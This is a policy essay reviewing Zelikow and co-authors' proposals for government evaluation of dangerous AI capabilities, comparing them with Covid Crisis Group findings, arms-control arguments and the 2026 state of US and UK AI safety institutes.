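Zelikow and his co-authors would accept that test. They want the government to regulate the evaluation work for safety and security as it regulates work with the most extreme biohazards. They cite RAND researchers who have outlined very strict security levels for AI systems and think the highest is probably necessary, though hard to reach without substantial government help. They think the evaluation work would also help intelligence agencies notice when somebody else is building a harmful model, because a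 team that has built one knows what signs to look for.

Strict security lowers the risk without removing it. The Covid Crisis Group describes a 2019 leak at a veterinary vaccine company in Lanzhou, China, that infected thousands of people with the bacterial disease brucellosis. A stolen model also could not be recalled, just like the open-weights models that worry Zelikow and his coauthors. Warning signs may be hard to spot, because Cross and Carus say that weapons research is almost indistinguishable from civilian biology, and training an AI for harm may look from outside like training one for anything else. Zelikow and his coauthors are right that existing models are the place to start, but their answer to the objection is incomplete because they give no rule for deciding when to go further.

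### Zelikow's earlier position on risky research

The Covid Crisis Group considered a "massive, global effort" to regulate the most hazardous biological research "now essential." Twenty months later, the AI report called efforts to improve biotechnology controls after Covid "discouraging" and national oversight of highly risky research "disappointing," even in the United States.

These positions are mostly consistent. The group already admitted that the world's record was poor and that some would break the rules. It advised starting with the governments that had the most knowledge, will and ability, which is close to the AI report's preference for a small coalition. Disappointment that something failed is also consistent with having wanted it to succeed. Any remaining difference in tone need not mean that Zelikow changed his mind, because the earlier book had many authors. *Lessons from the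 Covid Wars* (Aragon 2023) gives the number as 34.

The AI report conflicts with the Covid Crisis Group mainly in its vaccine analogy. The Wuhan Institute of Virology and its foreign partners collected bat viruses and studied dangerous combinations of them, hoping to identify threats early enough for researchers to develop drugs and vaccines. The AI report recommends almost exactly this approach of exploring the danger first. The Covid Crisis Group did not decide whether this research caused the pandemic, but it wrote that the risks of such collecting "may outweigh the benefits." It thought governments might do better to watch for the first human infections.

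Zelikow and his co-authors present vaccine research as a model without mentioning the group's doubts. He could fairly reply that a planned attack, unlike a natural outbreak, might hit many places at once and leave no time to respond to early cases, but they don't make that distinction.

### The case for arms control

If building harmful models is so risky, rivals might instead agree to limits. Ferguson wants the United States and China to create a nonproliferation regime for models as capable as Mythos, like the one for nuclear weapons. He also wants a binding agreement among the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

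Zelikow and his co-authors think older forms of arms control are poorly suited to AI because companies control the technology and governments have not seriously studied how adversaries might use it against them. Past agreements relied on some understanding of what the other side needed for its security, and on practical ways to check compliance. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Zelikow and his co-authors are right to find the record of the Biological Weapons Convention discouraging, since the Soviet Union secretly continued its program on a large scale after the treaty banned such work.

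Ferguson draws a different lesson from the Cold War. He says the Soviets wouldn't discuss limits until they had caught up, but China needs to talk now because it is behind and vulnerable to an American first move. But the Soviets were also behind and vulnerable in the late 1940s. Ferguson answers that Washington showed restraint then and shows much less now. That difference explains why China might be afraid, but not why it would trust an agreement.

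The strongest objection is that Zelikow doesn't explain how either side would check that the other was complying. Cross and Carus borrow the term "dead zone" for technologies that look alike in military and civilian use and are found throughout the civilian economy. Inspectors would need costly and intrusive access and could still miss violations. Cross and Carus are writing about biotechnology, but the description fits AI well.

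Ferguson is more persuasive when he argues that Beijing has rational grounds to fear the American lead. A secret American program to train harmful models would do little to reassure it, even if the purpose were defensive. Cross and Carus offer some comfort, because they find little evidence that this kind of mutual fear explains past biological weapons programs. A decade of Russian accusations about American laboratories has also not led other countries to start such programs.

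A narrower agreement to keep biological weapons capabilities from terrorists might be possible. In the Hoover Institution interview, Zelikow said that the United States could talk with China about general AI safety and about a group of countries that supply the technology, but could not admit it to the inner circle that studies the most dangerous capabilities. On the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks argued that biological weapons are of more interest to rogue actors than to superpowers, so Washington and Beijing both have reason to stop such capabilities from spreading. This agreement would not require either government to give up its own research. It would not address the danger from hostile governments, which Zelikow and his co-authors put first.

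## The defenses they want built, and the lessons of Covid

Zelikow and his co-authors don't expect treaties or restrictions to stop a hostile government, so their plan depends on defenses. They want governments to evaluate threats, develop countermeasures, and prepare society for attacks that get through. They don't follow any one threat through all three tasks, so two invented examples may help.

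In the first, a small group that includes a trained biologist retrains an open-weights model to help alter a respiratory virus so that current vaccines work poorly against it. In the second, a hostile government trains its own model on sensor data stolen from water utilities, hoping to shut down many plants at once.

### The three tasks

Evaluators could study the virus plot fairly directly by downloading the same model, retraining it the same way and measuring how much it helps people with different levels of skill. For the water attack, they would have to build a stand-in for the hidden model using intelligence reports and data from real water plants.

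Both jobs need AI researchers working beside virologists or control engineers, and companies can outbid governments for the AI researchers. Zelikow and colleagues wrote in 2024 that governments had neither the technical teams nor the infrastructure for this work, although the United States was planning secure computing at the Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories. They want a lead institution that can work inside the frontier companies while protecting their trade secrets. It would keep its distance from the agencies that regulate the companies, presumably because companies will be less open with anyone who might penalize them.

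The countermeasure to the altered virus might be a new vaccine, plus a warning to companies that sell synthetic DNA about which orders to refuse. For the water plants, it might be a patch and a way to recognize the attack in network traffic. Zelikow and his co-authors think this work may require training advanced AI on classified intelligence, police records or government sensor data. A company could hardly go back to selling a model after training it on those secrets. They suggest that companies might set up separate subsidiaries for security work, but warn that this would be expensive and could fragment the companies' management.

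Preparedness helps when the first two tasks fail. A country is better prepared for the virus if its laboratories notice strange illnesses quickly and its factories can switch to making a new vaccine. A water utility is better prepared if its staff can run the plant by hand. These measures work even if the evaluators spent years studying a different virus or software flaw.

If nobody can predict the worst dangers, as the authors insist, preparedness should matter at least as much as the other two tasks. Yet they give it only two short paragraphs, which include their warnings about hackers and biology.

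### A small coalition and its private partners

The authors want allied governments to share the most sensitive work from the start. The core of this *coalition defense* would grow out of the British and American AI safety institutes, which had already agreed to test models together. The authors would not automatically add Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. They think each new member should have something to contribute, and they expected choosing members to be among the hardest decisions of 2025.

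Their case for a coalition is mostly practical. Frontier companies employ people from many countries, who may not want to work for only one country's advantage. Outside China, the hardware comes mainly from the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. They also warn that American rules on exporting military technology are bound to hinder the coalition. They would build a looser group of technology suppliers around this core, and a still wider scientific exchange around that group. Both would be open to China.

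Private companies would do most of the work, because the authors see no prospect that governments can match the companies' money, staff and experience. Governments would offer contracts that last longer than an annual budget, so that a company could justify building what the work requires. In return, a company that received public support could not use it to gain an unfair advantage over its competitors.

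Zelikow and his co-authors would rather make the partnership attractive to companies than force them into it, but they keep compulsion as an option. They read the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national defense, as allowing the government to make companies take part. They think the government could also claim chips and electricity ahead of other customers, and even commandeer Nvidia's production.

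They call for "a massive public effort" but give no budget and don't list the vaccines, laboratories, sensors or repairs to computer networks they want. In his interview with the Hoover Institution, Zelikow said that government should be able to use the companies' skills and capital "without relying mostly on taxpayer appropriations." That is reasonable for threat evaluation, since the companies are building frontier models anyway, but much less so for preparedness, because no company profits from a vaccine factory that stands idle until an attack.

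### What the Covid Crisis Group found

Zelikow had already spent more than two years working on preparedness. In 2022 he told the Niskanen Center, a Washington policy institute, that several foundations, led by Eric Schmidt's, had approached him at the end of 2020 about a national Covid commission. Schmidt therefore helped pay for the Covid project before he co-wrote the AI report. Congress never created the commission, so the planning group published its own findings as *Lessons from the Covid War*.

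In *How America Lost the COVID-19 War*, Zelikow (2023) says the group interviewed nearly 300 people. He conducted the interviews himself, often with his advisers joining him. Interviews are a good way to learn what officials knew and why they acted as they did, but a private group couldn't demand government records. Zelikow had told the Niskanen Center that access to records was one of the main reasons to have an official commission. The book's explanations of what went wrong are therefore well-informed judgments rather than proof.

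The book's central finding is that American science was far ahead of the country's ability to apply it. Zelikow wrote that the United States spent more public money on the crisis than any other country and had excellent vaccines, but suffered many more casualties than any other affluent country. The book treats the pandemic as a war with four tasks, which Aragon quotes in his review: prevent and warn, contain the attack, defend communities, and fight back with tests, medicines and vaccines.

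The United States did best at developing vaccines and badly at knowing where the virus was. Zelikow told the Niskanen Center that American officials had to ask Israelis and Danes what they were learning about the virus. Without good information, governments locked down many places before the virus had spread much there, and people in those places had run out of patience by the dangerous autumn and winter of 2020.

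The group considered Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine program, a great success, though not mainly a scientific one. The program bought promising vaccines in advance and managed their manufacture and distribution. Pfizer did not need or use it for research. The group also concluded that "go it alone" national policies had backfired, both for people's health and for American business, while hurried international efforts probably saved millions of lives.

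For the next outbreak, the group wanted a global early-warning system and an undersecretary for national health security at the Department of Health and Human Services, according to CIDRAP News' *High-level group distills failures, successes of US COVID response*. The undersecretary proposal is slightly at odds with what Zelikow had told the Niskanen Center a year earlier, that government's main problem was its "software," meaning that people didn't know what to do, rather than its "hardware" of agencies and offices. He said officials should define the task before deciding who should do it.

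Nathan Paxton, who works on biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, agrees with much of the diagnosis but calls remedies of this kind "technocratic and even oligarchic." He argues that new command structures and training for officials give ordinary people no reason to cooperate. He points to the group's own examples of successful school testing, which combined voluntary participation, community volunteers and partnerships with business.

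Paxton's criticism is fairer as a judgment of the book's recommendations than of Zelikow himself, who had praised cities that worked with churches and businesses and had called for far more community health workers. It applies more strongly to the AI report. The report does say that democratic governments, not evaluators, should weigh an AI product's risks against its benefits. But it gives citizens almost no part in its defensive plan, much of which would be secret, even though a viral attack would again require millions of people to trust official advice.

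### From Covid to a deliberate attack

Zelikow has rarely connected the two projects. When the Hoover interviewer brought up his Covid work, Zelikow talked about new biology and weak biodefenses without mentioning any of the book's findings. The clearest link came in 2022, when he proposed a national crisis-management network that officials would practice using in peacetime. He wanted it to handle pandemics, cyber disasters, nuclear explosions and catastrophic terrorism, but he didn't mention AI.

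Other parallels are easy to see but have to be inferred, because the AI report doesn't attribute these ideas to the pandemic. Warp Speed's advance purchases resemble the long-term contracts in the report, and the failure of national vaccine policies supports working with allies.

The Covid findings supply much of the missing list of what a country needs for biological preparedness. Apart from the crisis network, they offer much less on cyberattacks.

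The lessons of Covid also raise a problem for the AI report. If the United States failed in 2020 because it couldn't apply what it knew, more knowledge about threats may not be what it needs most. The authors could answer that scientists already understood viruses well in 2020, while almost nobody in government was studying what an enemy could do with frontier AI. That justifies starting with evaluation, but not neglecting the factories, health workers and utility repairs needed to act on the findings.

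An attack also differs from a natural outbreak because someone planned it. In *Biodefense Blind Spot*, Nabi (2026) argues that Washington wrongly treats the two as one problem. He says the government looks for natural variants in samples from patients and could miss an engineered pathogen unlike anything known. He thinks it should also watch DNA orders and sales of laboratory equipment. An attacker might design a virus to defeat existing vaccines. The government would also need to find out who was responsible, which doesn't matter in the same way in a natural pandemic.

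Nabi is right about these differences but overstates their importance. He cites a 2025 National Academies finding that AI could not yet design a pandemic virus from scratch, though AI has improved since. The group in the example above altered a known virus, which existing tests might still detect. Once people fall ill, the response requires the same hospital beds, drug trials and vaccine factories whether or not the infection was deliberate. The lessons of Covid therefore apply quite well to the later stages of an attack, but poorly to the early stages, when investigators are looking for a plot or trying to identify the attacker.

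### What an itemized program looks like

The AI report's missing list exists elsewhere, at least for biology. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in August, propose a program that covers the whole course of a biological attack. Matheny was one of the project's advisers. Zelikow was not among the authors or the core advisers, so the program is not evidence of what he wants. These are some of its main items:

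| Stage | What the authors propose |
|---|---|
| Prevention | Mandatory biosecurity tests for high-risk AI models; mandatory checks on DNA orders and the people who place them |
| Detection | National wastewater monitoring, with genetic sequencing that doesn't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance |
| Attribution | A library of the traces that genetic engineering leaves, to help investigators identify a pathogen's origin |
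| Readiness | A reserve of private laboratories, computing power and factories that government can call on in an emergency |
| Response | Standing contracts for clinical trials at major hospitals; prototype vaccines for the most dangerous virus families |
| Resilience | Emergency field teams, regular exercises and more drug manufacturing in the United States |

Several of the proposals respond to failures that the Covid Crisis Group described. According to CIDRAP News, the group found that the federal government refused early in the pandemic to release billions of dollars already set aside for emergencies. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would create a trust fund for early warning, with emergency money that becomes available automatically. Their industrial reserve is modeled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which airlines promise aircraft to the military for emergencies. Companies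 could use their equipment for ordinary business until the government needs it, so factories wouldn't sit idle.

The program also includes measures aimed at attackers, a subject the pandemic lessons mostly don't cover. Screening might stop the group in the example from buying the DNA it needs, and the library of engineering traces might help investigators find the group afterward. The larger aim is to make attacks less attractive, because an enemy gains little from an outbreak that a country quickly contains. This should work better against a calculating government than against a cult that wants to kill as many people as possible, which would have less reason to hold back even though its attack might fail.

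The two reports also differ on how much to compel companies. Zelikow and his co-authors would begin with voluntary guidance for AI companies and turn it into technical standards later. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want binding rules now, softened by tax credits and protection from lawsuits. The case for binding rules is strong for DNA sales, because an attacker can buy from whichever company doesn't check.

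### What governments had built by late 2026

The American institute that Zelikow hoped to build on has become weaker. It was first called the AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST gives it a broad remit that includes testing American and foreign systems and leading unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It has usefully assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weights model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, but that model is a public product rather than adversary-designed AI.

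The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. IFP, a Washington think tank, includes part of a government loan and puts the center's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million. It estimates that even a minimal version of the center needs $26 million a year. FedScoop (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in January that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources."

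The center also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. The move could give evaluators more influence, but critics fear that it will let politics shape their findings. The halt in publishing more clearly harms Zelikow's plan, in which published evaluations help companies and courts decide what counts as reasonable care.

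Some of the secret work may be happening elsewhere. A new executive order on AI security gave instructions to the Treasury secretary, the head of the National Security Agency and others, according to a June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026). The public wouldn't necessarily know if those agencies were now studying what an enemy could build.

Britain has come much closer to what the authors wanted. Its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in early 2025, with a new team on criminal misuse and closer ties to the security services, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. The institute lists £66 million in annual funding and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

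The rest of the package covers all three tasks the authors set out. It includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, an arrangement much like the partnership Zelikow described. Another £130 million goes to cyber defense, including a center that will search critical infrastructure for weaknesses. That center might find the flaw in the water plants, though each utility would still have to fix it. These promises were made a few weeks ago, so it is too early to judge the results.

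The United States has instead given up some of its biodefenses since 2023, when Zelikow wrote that it was no better prepared than in early 2020. In its summary of an April workshop, CGSR (2026), a security research center at Lawrence Livermore, described the "stand down" of several national biosecurity institutions, including the White House office that coordinated them. In July the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) added AI to its list of technology priorities and called for investment in surveillance, countermeasures and the screening of DNA orders.
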